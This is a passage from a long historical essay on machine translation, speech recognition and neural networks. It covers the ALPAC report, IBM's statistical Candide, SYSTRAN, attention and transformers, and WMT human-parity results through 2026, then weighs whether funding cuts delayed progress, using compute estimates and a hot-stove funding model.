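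| | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Fluency 1994 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 | Adequacy 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Systran | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Human translators | – | 0.83 | – | – | 0.84 | – |

The texts and the judging changed between rounds, so only scores from the same year are comparable. In 1992 and 1993, Candide's translations read better than Systran's but lost more of the meaning, which fits Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth text with hidden mistakes. In 1994, Systran scored higher on both measures.

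The statistical method therefore did not win these contests, but after about five years of work, and using very little knowledge of French, it came close to a system that had been developed for more than two decades. Candide had also learned from parliamentary debates, which are quite unlike newspaper articles.

Candide did better as an aid to translators. In 1992, translators who corrected its output in a special editor took 69 percent as long as those working without it, and in 1993 they took 63 percent as long. This was an advance, because ALPAC's translators had gained nothing on average from correcting machine output.

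### From words to phrases

The stray "of" in "You need of the whole benefits available" comes from translating the French "de" separately, when the whole phrase "avoir besoin de" means "to need". Phrase-based systems, which Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu described in an influential 2003 paper, store such phrases whole.

A phrase-based system first uses models like IBM's to match up the words in a parallel corpus. It then collects every short run of words that matches a run in the other language, and counts how often each pair occurs. To translate a new sentence, it cuts the sentence into phrases it has seen before, translates each one, tries different orders, and uses a language model to choose the result that reads best. Koehn and his colleagues found that phrases longer than three words hardly helped.

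Google opened a statistical translation service in 2006. By 2014, according to Hutchins, very few researchers still worked only with rules. He attributes this to the large corpora by then available, free software for the basic steps, and accepted automatic scores. The best known of these scores, BLEU, came from IBM in 2002. It counts the words and short phrases that a machine translation shares with a human one, which made it cheap to run translation research by the common task method that had worked for speech.

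Phrase-based systems still translated each phrase largely on its own. They usually could not use the context that determined a word's meaning unless that context was in the same phrase or just before it.

### Encoder, decoder and attention

Neural translation removed this limit. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google trained a translation system with an encoder and a decoder, like those in today's speech recognizers. The encoder turned each sentence into a single list of numbers, which was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Other researchers found that such systems translated long sentences badly.

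Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved this problem in the same year with a technique called attention. Their encoder produces a separate list of numbers for each source word, and the decoder looks back at all of them before it writes each new word. It gives every source word a score *s* for how relevant it is at that moment, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*a*<sub>*i*</sub> = *e*<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*s*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>

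Suppose the system is translating "la maison bleue" and has written "the". English puts the adjective first, so the next word should be "blue". With made-up scores and lists of only two numbers, the calculation could look like this:

| Source word | Score | Weight | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| la | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 1) |
| maison | 1 | 0.11 | (4, 2) |
| bleue | 3 | 0.84 | (1, 5) |

The decoder receives the weighted average of the three lists, which is about (1.3, 4.5). This is close to the list for "bleue", so the decoder writes "blue". It then calculates new scores for the next word, and "maison" should get most of the weight.

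The decoder's weights resemble the fractions in Model 1, which gave 1/3 of the credit for "maison" to "the" and 2/3 to "house". Both systems learn which words correspond without anyone marking them. But Model 1 has one fixed set of probabilities for each word, while the decoder's weights depend on the whole sentence and the translation so far.

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which also uses attention within the source text. The list of numbers for an ambiguous word such as "pen" can then include information from "toy" or "box", even if they are several sentences away. Most large language models are transformers.

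### Google's new system

Google began replacing its phrase-based system with a neural one in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. It reported that the new system had reduced translation errors by an average of 60 percent. This figure was based on people's ratings of translated single sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, not a count of mistakes. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system had closed 60 percent of the gap between the old one and human translators. From English to Spanish, it closed 87 percent.

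This was an unusually large gain for a single change of system. A neural system had come close to human scores on separate, mostly simple sentences, so claims that machines could translate as well as people were likely to follow.

### The claim of parity with humans

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to machine and human translations. Bilingual judges had rated about 2,000 sentences from a public test, one at a time.

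Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators, who chose between a human translation and a machine translation. On accuracy, translators who saw single sentences preferred the machine 50 percent of the time and the human 41 percent. Those who saw whole articles preferred the machine 37 percent of the time and the human 52 percent. Some mistakes were visible only across a whole article, such as the machine translating the name of one app in several different ways.

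Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences had originally been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. Such text tends to be simpler and is easier to translate back. The human translations were clearly better than the machine's on sentences first written in Chinese.

Microsoft's result was correct by its own definition, and its researchers made the re-tests possible by releasing their data. But the definition was too weak to support the headline, because people normally read articles rather than shuffled sentences.

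### Machines and human translators in 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run an annual contest since 2006, and people now judge the systems on longer passages in context. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 16 language pairs. The organizers deliberately picked difficult texts. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translated passage and then scored it from 0 to 100, and they scored a professional agency's translation the same way.

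| Translation | Human | Best system | Name of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | GPT-4.1 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
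| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Algharb |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Fifteen of the pairs included a human translation for comparison. The human translation was clearly the best in five of them (the four at the top of the table and Japanese to Chinese) and tied for first in Korean. In the other nine, at least one system scored higher. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the human translation was first or tied for first in seven of 11 pairs in 2024, though the languages and texts were different.

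The machines' lead is less certain in some languages than it appears in the table. One annotator judged all the Czech to German translations, and the annotators for Chinese often disagreed. For Serbian, however, a translation researcher rechecked 40 documents, giving credit for idiomatic passages as well as marking errors. The human translation had slightly more idiomatic passages, but Gemini's was still rated higher.

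The human translations were also flawed. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined detailed error annotations from earlier WMT contests and found at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the agencies' work is not checked as carefully as a sworn translation or a published book would be. So the best systems now often beat ordinary paid translation, though not necessarily the best a person can do. ALPAC also compared the machines of 1965 with ordinary paid translation.

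For its 2026 contest, WMT planned to encourage translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and to do without a human translation for many of the 23 language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked that year's entries with an AI judge. Corrected machine output came first or second in all six language pairs where it was entered, while translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13. The low rank of the from-scratch translations is weak evidence against human translators because, as the paper acknowledges, an AI judge may simply prefer translations that stay close to the wording of the original. The high rank of corrected machine output fits Bar-Hillel's 1960 recommendation of a partnership between a machine and a post-editor.

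### Where the systems fail

The systems of 2025 did worst in languages with little training text. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, no system scored above 10, and many produced Swahili instead. The human translation scored only 9.6, and the Maasai annotators agreed with one another less than those for any other language, so the low scores may reflect the judging as much as the systems. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems produced the standard Arabic used in newspapers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.6 in Egyptian Arabic, 18 points below the human translation.

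Speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The best system for Estonian averaged 71 on speech and 97 on fiction. The fiction score is not evidence that machines can translate novels well, because the text was two chapters of an amateur story that the organizers had not selected for difficulty, and marking errors does not measure whether a translation keeps an author's voice. Special tests also found problems with slang, misspellings, technical terms and grammatical gender.

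Automatic scores can hide such failures. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scoring in all but one of the 2025 language pairs, yet human judges usually placed it lower. Its developers had used similar scoring programs to train it. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues report in *In the Blind* (2026) that when several systems had to translate a film dialogue into Kazakh, one produced fluent Russian instead. Three automatic scoring programs all rated the Russian version best.

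### ALPAC's verdict

ALPAC was right about the near term. For decades after its report, most readers would not have wanted unedited machine translations of general text. Hutchins notes that a Canadian system was translating weather reports by 1976, but weather reports use a tiny vocabulary and repeat a few sentence patterns. Unedited machine translation became widely used only when free websites offered it in the late 1990s, about 30 years after the report, and its users cared more about speed than quality.

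The committee favored the scientific study of language, but the engineers who revived the field mostly ignored meaning and counted words. Pierce's warning about miniature models of language proved more accurate, since the statistical systems needed millions of sentences.

ALPAC's view that machine translation was not a very valuable goal has aged worse than its other judgments. It dismissed the demand for free translations, but in 2016 Google reported that its free service was translating more than 100 billion words a day, about a million times as many as the Air Force's system in 1964. Most of those words would never have gone to a paid translator. ALPAC could still have been right that American agencies did not need to pay for more research on translating Russian in 1966, because it had good evidence about those agencies, but it had very little evidence about anyone else.

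### Bar-Hillel and the toy box

Bar-Hillel was right that the methods of 1960 could not supply the everyday knowledge needed to translate "The box was in the pen". Phrase-based systems also lacked this knowledge but were still useful, so useful translation needed much less knowledge of the world than high-quality translation did.

Bar-Hillel's sentence is no longer a good test, because it has appeared in so many books and articles that a language model has probably seen it along with the answer. It may also be too easy, since a system might choose "playpen" just because "toy" and a child's name are nearby, which is roughly the method Weaver proposed and Bar-Hillel rejected.

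A better test uses pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". French has to translate "it" as *il* for the trophy or *elle* for the suitcase. Since only one word differs, the translator has to work out which object is too big or too small. In 2021 Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich found sentences like these extremely hard for neural translation systems, which often made a default choice and missed the decisive word. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 got 87.5 percent right on a large English test of the same kind, where guessing would get 50 percent.

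Nearly all the teams in the 2025 contest built their systems on large language models, so the best translation systems now very probably use the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind. They acquired it by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, rather than from a universal encyclopedia, the idea he had dismissed. Some people would not call this knowledge, but Bar-Hillel's argument was about whether the translation would be correct, and it now usually is.

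He was therefore right about what high-quality translation requires and wrong that no "imaginable program" could provide it. His advice that a person should check the output as long as mistakes sometimes occur has held up better than his proof, because mistakes still occur. For example, someone who reads neither Kazakh nor Russian would not notice that the translated film dialogue was in the wrong language.

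## Whether the loss of support delayed success

The slow recovery of these fields has three common explanations. One is that critics delayed progress by decades by driving away funding and students. Another is that nobody could have succeeded much sooner, because the methods needed faster computers and more data. The third is that the criticism helped by pushing researchers toward better methods.

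If the cuts were the main cause, research should have got further in places where support continued, and there were several of these.

### How widespread the cuts were

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that artificial intelligence suffered no general collapse from 1974 to 1980, the years popular histories often call the "first AI winter" because money and interest supposedly dried up. Membership of the artificial intelligence interest group within the ACM, an American computing society, almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven had joined the group. Haigh suspects that the cuts hurt most at a few famous laboratories that depended on Pentagon contracts. People from those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

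Membership figures measure interest, not research money, and the field's leaders mostly favored symbolic programs, so the figures don't show that neural networks or translation were doing well. Haigh accepts that American money for translation dried up after ALPAC. But the figures do show that the country had no shortage of people who wanted to work on artificial intelligence during the "lost decades", though most of them were working on something other than neural networks or translation.

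In his next column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh places the real AI winter after the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, and describes it as a two-decade slump. IBM's work on translation and much of DARPA's work on speech took place during that slump, so these two recoveries did not depend on AI as a whole doing well.

### Translation systems after 1966

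SYSTRAN, the rule-based system that competed with IBM's Candide in the 1990s, developed in the years after ALPAC. Its inventor, Peter Toma, had worked on the Georgetown system. Pigott (1993), in *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*, writes that ALPAC "put a complete stop" to American funding of translation research, but that Toma persuaded the German Research Foundation to support him. He had a working prototype by 1967, and the US Air Force installed a version in 1969.

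American funding for this kind of work soon returned. *Optimization of SYSTRAN System* (Toma, Kozilik and Perwin) describes a contract under which the Air Force paid Toma's company to improve the system from October 1970. NASA later paid for an English-Russian version for the Apollo-Soyuz space mission. The government was willing to pay for improvements to a system it could use, though it had largely stopped paying for new approaches.

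The Air Force also found a cheaper way to use the output. *Machine Translation in the USAF* (Bostad, 1986) describes a program that flagged places where SYSTRAN was likely to be wrong, such as unknown words, rearranged phrases and about 40 words that it often mistranslated. Editors looked only at these places, about 20 percent of a text, and could get through 15 to 20 pages an hour. Readers sent back only about 1 percent of the translations for more editing.

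Bostad, who worked at the Air Force center, says it translated 50,000 to 60,000 Russian pages a year. Pigott (1983), in *Systran Machine Translation at the EC Commission*, puts the figure at about 100,000, but he was writing from Luxembourg and may have known less about the center's work. Either figure suggests that ALPAC had been too pessimistic about whether the Air Force would find machine translation useful.

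The European Commission, which had to publish in six languages, bought SYSTRAN in 1976. Wheeler (1984), in *Changes and improvements to the European Commission's Systran MT system 1976/84*, recalls that it came with a dictionary of about 6,000 entries. That year a BBC film crew waited more than five hours for SYSTRAN to translate one paragraph, according to The Independent's *Network*.

By mid-1983 the Commission had spent about 4.5 million ECU on development (the ECU, the European Community's unit of account, was worth very roughly a dollar). Its translators had put 4,400 pages through the system in 1981 and 1982, so development had cost about 1,000 ECU per page. *Systran at the Commission of the European Communities* (Pigott, 1989) reports that a team of 35 people was working on 12 language pairs in 1989, yet the Commission had translated only 4,000 pages with the system in 1988. By 1995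 it was translating 170,000 pages a year, and staff could send a text by email from their own computers and get it back in six minutes. Much of the benefit therefore depended on office networks, which larger research budgets in the 1970s would not have provided.

Canada had the clearest early success. A group at the University of Montreal began work in 1970 and built Météo, the weather-report system that was running by 1976. The group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals. According to Hutchins, it could not handle the manuals' long strings of nouns, and the project ended in 1981. The method suited the narrow language of weather reports but did not extend well to freer text.

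### Eurotra and Japan

The European Community's largest effort was Eurotra, which it approved in 1982. CORDIS's *Research and development programme (EEC) for a machine translation system* gives the official aim as "an operational system prototype" for a limited subject and kind of text, covering all the Community's official languages. When Spain and Portugal joined, the number of languages rose from seven to nine, and the number of translation directions from 42 to 72.

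Eurotra's linguists wrote rules that turned a sentence into an abstract structure showing its verb and the verb's arguments. The program replaced the words in that structure with words of the target language, and further rules turned the result into a sentence. Every language needed its own grammar and dictionary, which teams at some 17 university institutes had to write by hand and keep compatible.

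*EUROTRA* (Arnold and Sadler, 1991) puts Eurotra's budget for 1985 to 1990 at about 44 million ECU, roughly half from the European Community and the rest from member states. The program produced no operational system. Arnold and Sadler, who had worked on it for years, reply that nobody had intended to build a usable product and that Eurotra had a second aim, to spread expertise in computational linguistics across Europe. They have a good case on the second aim, but the program did not meet even the more modest goal of a prototype ready for industrial development.

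Oakley (1995), in *To Do the Right Thing for the Wrong Reason*, agrees that Eurotra built a strong research community. But he criticizes it for putting too much effort into grammar and almost none into testing, and for ignoring corpora, on which the statistical method depends.

Japan's national project, Mu, had a similar design. Makoto Nagao led it at Kyoto University, and from 1986 engineers turned the prototype into a system for translating scientific abstracts. Mu influenced many of the commercial systems that Japanese computer companies sold in the 1980s, most of which needed a lot of human help.

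*U.S. Government Support and Use of Machine Translation* (Pedtke, 1997) compares total spending on translation research and development from 1978 to 1993. The United States spent $20 million, Europe about $70 million and Japan about $200 million. Pedtke worked for the Air Force center that used SYSTRAN and was arguing for a larger budget, so he had a reason to stress the gap. But even if the true gap was much smaller, the United States had spent the least public money, and the statistical method came from a US company.

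### Why none of them found the statistical method

The Montreal group worked on English and French in Canada, whose parliamentary debates IBM later used, but it had no reason to think that counting words in those debates would work.

Most of the people in these projects were linguists or programmers who saw translation as a matter of rules. Even Toma, who distrusted linguistic theory, improved SYSTRAN by adding dictionary entries and special cases. His customers also needed translations right away, and a statistical system would have been worse than SYSTRAN for years. After about five years of work, Candide still preserved less of the meaning than SYSTRAN did. The IBM group had no translation customers, and it had come from speech recognition, where it had already seen statistical methods outperform grammatical rules.

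American researchers had tried something related before ALPAC. In the 1950s a group at the RAND Corporation used statistics to extract a glossary and grammatical information from a large collection of Russian physics articles. A program produced rough translations, editors corrected them, and the group revised the glossary and the rules before repeating the cycle. But Hutchins adds that RAND's David Hays, later a member of ALPAC, went on to develop a way of analyzing sentences by grammar. Interest in statistics at RAND seems to have weakened even while the work was still funded.

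The timing of the later work is the strongest evidence that the American cuts did not delay the statistical method for very long. In 1981 Nagao proposed translating a sentence by finding similar sentences that people had already translated. Experiments with this idea began only toward the end of the 1980s, in Japan and at a Dutch software company. IBM started its translation work in 1987. Groups on three continents with very different funding histories turned to stored human translations within a few years of one another. The most likely common cause is that digital text and computers able to search it had become much easier to get.

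Oakley suspects that more spending on language resources would only have produced more people with a stake in "not changing from a traditional linguistic approach". This is one evaluator's aside, but it fits what happened. Europe and Japan had large groups committed to rule-based translation, and the new method came from outsiders.

### Neural networks outside the United States

Research on neural networks continued through the 1970s in the Soviet Union, Japan and Finland. Some of it solved problems that American groups had given up on.

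Alexey Ivakhnenko's group in Kyiv was training networks with several layers by the late 1960s. Each unit took two inputs and computed

*y* = *a* + *bx*<sub>1</sub> + *cx*<sub>2</sub> + *dx*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *ex*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *fx*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>

The computer built a first layer by trying many pairs of inputs and choosing the six coefficients that made each unit's output as close as possible to the right answer. It tested the units on data it had set aside and kept only the best. Their outputs became the inputs to the next layer, and the computer added layers until the test error stopped falling. In 1971 Ivakhnenko described a network with eight layers.

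A single unit of this kind can compute exclusive-or, with *b* and *c* equal to 1, *d* equal to −2 and the other coefficients zero. The method also trains every unit directly on the final answer, so it avoids the problem Widrow could not solve, which was how to work out each unit's share of the error. The drawback is that no unit can learn an intermediate task the way the hidden units in Rumelhart's family-tree network did.

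In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari published a method in 1967 for training layered networks by changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error. One of his students used it to train a small network with two adjustable layers on patterns that a single layer could not separate. Amari reported this in a Japanese book in 1968, the year before *Perceptrons* came out, and few people abroad noticed.

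Kunihiko Fukushima, at the laboratories of the broadcaster NHK, anticipated two features of the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. In 1969 he used the same kind of unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. By 1980 he had built the neocognitron, whose units applied the same weights to different patches of the picture. In a simulation, it learned to recognize a few handwritten digits even when they were shifted or distorted. But Fukushima did not have backpropagation, and each layer of the neocognitron learned patterns without feedback on whether the final answer was right.

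Teuvo Kohonen in Finland first worked on memories that recall a whole pattern from part of it. In 1982 he introduced the self-organizing map, a grid of units that each have their own weights. For each input, the computer finds the unit whose weights match it best, then moves the weights of that unit and its neighbors a little closer to the input. After many inputs, neighboring units respond to similar things. Kohonen's group used such a map in a machine that typed out spoken Finnish. They called it a phonetic typewriter, the name Pierce had used for the machine he thought impossible. Theirs was less general than the machine Pierce had in mind, since it had to adjust to each speaker and Finnish spelling follows pronunciation closely.

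These researchers had support and produced several of the parts that later networks needed. But support alone was not enough, since none of them developed a general training method that others widely adopted. The American decline probably still caused some delay, because it left few people in the United States to read, test and combine this work. Amari's result, for example, was very close to what Widrow's and Rosen's groups had been looking for.

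### Speech in Japan and at Bell Laboratories

The halt at Bell Laboratories after Pierce's letter was short. Pierce retired from Bell in 1971, according to his Caltech oral history, *John R. Pierce*. James Flanagan, who led speech research at Bell, says work on recognizing speech and speakers began there in about 1974 (*James L. Flanagan, Recipient of the 2005 IEEE Medal of Honor*, Speech Technology). He proposed that Bell and NTT exchange researchers, and Fumitada Itakura of NTT was the first to come, staying for two years.

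Itakura's recognizer stored one spoken example of each word. Because people vary in speed each time they say a word, the program stretched or squeezed the example, by up to a factor of two at any point, to match the new sound as closely as possible. It did this for each word in the vocabulary, dropping poor matches early, and chose the best fit. The program recognized 97.3 percent of 2,000 test words spoken by one man over a telephone, from a vocabulary of 200 Japanese place names. It took 22 times as long as the speech, or about 13 seconds for a typical word.

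Itakura also worked on a system for booking airline seats by voice. Bell engineers were still using his principle years later. *Microprocessor Implementation of an LPC-Based Isolated Word Recognizer* (Ackenhusen and Rabiner, 1981) describes a version built around an Intel microprocessor. AT&T (2013), in a note to an archive film, reports that one of the laboratory's systems recognized 127 words in 1979 and took five times the length of the speech to process it. A 1989 system recognized 132 words and responded almost at once. The company concludes that the ideas were ready in 1979 but the computers were too slow. That is reasonable for a system with such a small vocabulary, but it provides little evidence about dictation.

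Bell's choice of problems probably delayed its work on larger vocabularies more than the halt did. *Speech Recognition Research at AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1988) lists systems for dialing, order entry and credit card numbers, and says that studies of continuous speech with vocabularies of 1,000 words or more had begun only "most recently". IBM had been working toward large vocabularies since the 1970s.

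NTT had started speech recognition research in the late 1960s and continued it after Pierce's letter. Sadaoki Furui joined its laboratories in 1970. About 20 years later, someone at a lecture there asked him how long machines would take to match human listeners, and he asked them to wait another 20 years. After a further 25 years, Furui wrote that useful systems were common but still well short of human ability. So NTT did not get decades ahead of the Americans, even though it had kept going. The loss of support seems to have delayed speech recognition by about five years at one important laboratory, and by much less in the field as a whole.

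### What a computer of 1970 could have trained

Neural networks provide the best evidence for a long delay, because the mathematics of backpropagation was available by 1970. Using it then would have depended partly on the computers available.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote in the early 1990s, is a useful test case. It trained a neural network with one hidden layer by playing against itself, and it played nearly as well as the best humans. By one estimate, the training took about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> arithmetic operations.

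One of the fastest computers of 1970 was the Control Data 7600, which cost about $5 million. It could carry out about 10 million arithmetic operations a second on carefully written programs, so the training would have taken

2 × 10<sup>13</sup> ÷ 10<sup>7</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 23 days

With the purchase price spread over five years, 23 days would cost about $63,000, excluding staff, electricity and repairs. That is more than the Office of Naval Research usually gave Rosenblatt in a year, and it pays for only one run. Researchers normally need many runs to find settings that work.

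The same arithmetic gives very different results for smaller and larger networks. The table also includes a slower machine that, like the one that ran Harpy, carries out 350,000 instructions a second.

| Network | Operations | Control Data 7600 | Slower machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (1980s) | about 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | about 1 hour | about 1½ days |
| TD-Gammon (1990s) | about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 23 days | 1.8 years |
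| ImageNet winner (2012) | about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | about 1,300 years | about 36,000 years |

The NETtalk figure assumes that its VAX computer carried out a million instructions a second for 12 hours. The ImageNet figure assumes about 4 billion operations for each of 100 million presentations. Both figures are rough, but an error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion.

Limited computing power therefore did not rule out a revival like that of 1986 in the early 1970s. Papert was right that the first backpropagation experiments could have run on older machines, and even NETtalk was feasible. A program like TD-Gammon was possible in principle but far too expensive for a field with little money. Deep learning as it appeared in 2012 was impossible. An earlier revival might have given researchers about a decade more experience with training networks, but it could not have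 brought the success of 2012 forward to 1980.

### Whether the text existed

Machine translation needed text more than it needed faster computers. IBM's first experiments used about 40,000 pairs of sentences from Canadian parliamentary debates, with about 800,000 words in each language. The collection of debates that researchers later shared begins in the mid-1970s, so a group working in 1970 could not have obtained it.

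Continued funding could have paid typists to enter translated text into a computer. At 40 words a minute, one person could type 1.6 million words in about 670 hours, or four months. The larger models that IBM published in 1993 used about 1.8 million sentence pairs. At 20 words a sentence, that is 72 million words across both languages, which would have taken one typist 15 years. At an assumed $5 an hour, the typing would have cost about $150,000, less than 1 percent of the $20 million that ALPAC counted for the previous decade. Researchers at Brown University had already put a million words of English into a computer by 1964. Printed translations were also available, including whole Soviet journals in English.

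The calculation was also manageable. If both sentences in a pair have 20 words, IBM's Model 1 has to process 400 possible word matches, or 720 million in each round for 1.8 million pairs. At ten operations per match, a Control Data 7600 would need about 12 minutes per round.

Memory was a worse problem. The machine's main memory held little more than half a million numbers, while a table for 9,000 English and 9,000 French words has 81 million possible entries. Most of these pairs never occur together, but the rest would still have been far too many to fit in memory, so the program would have had to work through them in pieces from disk or tape.

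A determined group could therefore have tried statistical translation on a small scale in the early 1970s. But it would have had to type out a huge text and use one of the world's most expensive computers to test an idea that most specialists thought mistaken. By the late 1980s, the text was available on tape and IBM had the computers. Cheaper data and computing made the experiment easy to justify, which may matter more than whether it had been possible earlier.

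### Whether the criticism improved the methods

The best evidence for this explanation comes from speech recognition, where Liberman credits DARPA's shared tests with answering Pierce's criticisms. But those tests began 17 years after Pierce's letter, and IBM's group had started its work for commercial reasons.

In translation, the critics mostly recommended approaches other than the ones that later succeeded. ALPAC wanted more linguistics, but Eurotra, which did a great deal of linguistics, produced no working system. ALPAC's advice to build tools for translators was better. Oakley estimates that if Eurotra's effort had gone into such tools, it might have come close to doubling the output of the Commission's translators.

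The details of Minsky and Papert's criticism were more useful than its conclusion. Exclusive-or, parity and symmetry became standard tests for the new networks of the 1980s. But researchers did not need *Perceptrons* to see that one layer was too few, because Ivakhnenko and Amari had started training networks with several layers before it appeared.

### What the comparison cannot settle

The American verdicts also reached the countries that kept paying for research. Officials in Japan and the Soviet Union had publicly endorsed ALPAC's conclusion and were only starting to reconsider it in the early 1980s. Comparing these countries with the United States therefore cannot show what would have happened without the report. Nearly all the translation projects that survived also used rules, so they are little evidence of what a large group of statisticians might have done.

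Discoveries also depend partly on luck, and fewer researchers means fewer chances. If each research group had a 2 percent chance every year of finding the right method, ten groups would have an 87 percent chance of finding it within ten years, while three groups would have only a 45 percent chance. The average wait would rise from about 5 years to about 17. Cuts could cause a long delay even if no single canceled project was close to success.

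Under the same invented numbers, four groups that kept their funding for ten years would all miss the method 45 percent of the time. SYSTRAN, Météo, Eurotra and Mu did not lead to statistical translation, but given those odds, this is only weak evidence that more research in the United States would have missed it too.

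## How learning from a failure can go too far, and what three cases can prove

A funder who stops paying for a field after bad results also stops learning about it. If those results were partly bad luck, no later results correct the funder's opinion. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either.

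*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, gives the example of people who have a bad first meal at a good restaurant. They don't go back, so they keep thinking it is bad, whereas people who have a good first meal at a bad restaurant return and discover their mistake. People therefore correct opinions that are too high more often than opinions that are too low. Denrell and March argue that this can make people and organizations look timid when they are only repeating what has worked. They found a bias against risky and new options, and a young research field is usually both risky and new.

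### A funder who quits when behind

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Each year a field returns +3 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6. The average return is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.6 a year, so the field is worth funding. But the funder stops funding it as soon as the running total is negative.

Let *q* be the probability that the funder eventually quits. With probability 0.6, the first year puts the total at −1 and the funder quits at once. With probability 0.4, the total rises to 3 and has to fall by four to reach −1. It can fall by only one a year, and the chance of ever dropping one level is *q* from any starting point, so the chance of dropping four levels is *q*<sup>4</sup>. Therefore

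*q* = 0.6 + 0.4*q*<sup>4</sup>

The two solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* ≈ 0.69. The second is right because the total tends to rise, so quitting is not certain. About 69 percent of funders therefore eventually abandon a field that would have paid off. Of every 100 funders, 60 quit after the first year and 9 more quit later.

If the field is instead bad and returns +3 with probability only 0.1, it averages −0.6 a year, and every funder eventually drops it. A few get a +3 first and stay for a while, then leave after later losses. The 69 percent who left the good field see no later returns from which they could learn that they were wrong.

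If the funder is more patient and quits only when the total reaches −4, the chance of dropping the good field falls to *q*<sup>4</sup>, or about 23 percent. But the funder now loses 4 on the bad field instead of 1, and stays with it for 6.7 years on average instead of 1.7. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off: whatever protects people from rejecting good options too early also makes them more likely to persist with bad ones.

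Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that cutting a budget instead of ending it does not completely remove the bias. In one of his examples, where the true average is zero, a learner sees two results, then collects ten more if their average was positive but only one more if it was negative. If the first two averaged +1, they add up to 2, and ten more results around zero bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two averaged −1, one more result leaves the expected average at −2/3. A bad start therefore affects the final average more than a good one, and about 59 percent of learners end up with an average below the true one. The bias fades as results accumulate, but this takes longer on a small budget.

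Denrell also considers learners who use Bayes' rule and so allow for how little they have seen. Their estimates are right on average, but under his assumptions most are too low, and a minority are high enough to offset them. A funder can therefore reason correctly from the evidence and still underrate a good field.

### Where the histories fit the model

The conference reviewer who dismissed IBM's statistical approach to translation in 1988 is a clear example. Specialists had held a low opinion of the idea for almost forty years, though hardly anyone had tested it.

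Neural networks also fit this pattern fairly well. Paul Werbos had a way to train networks with several layers, but neither Minsky nor the official Werbos later asked for funding took it up, so nobody collected the evidence that might have changed their minds.

People who abandon a field can also lose what they had learned about it. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, study decision-makers whose knowledge grows each time they accept an opportunity but falls back to a baseline each time they reject one. When Charles Rosen's group gave up networks for symbolic programs, it had to learn a new programming language, and its experience with networks was of little use in the new work. Returning to networks would have meant partly starting again.

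But the model has one funder, and each of these fields had several. If three funders decided independently about the good field above, the chance that all three would quit is 0.69<sup>3</sup>, or 33 percent. For six funders, it is 11 percent. The real funders were less independent, since officials in Japan and the Soviet Union endorsed ALPAC's conclusion. Still, somebody usually kept trying. Speech recognition resumed at Bell Laboratories with the help of a visitor from NTT, which had kept working on it.

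The model also assumes that the field is equally good every year. Machine translation in 1966 was more like a bad field that later became good, because the statistical method needed digital text and computing that were then scarce. A funder who had kept paying for similar experiments would probably have seen more losses. The avoidable mistake was to keep a low opinion of the field after text and computing had become plentiful. Neural networks are a partial exception, since computers of the early 1970s could have run the first backpropagation experiments.

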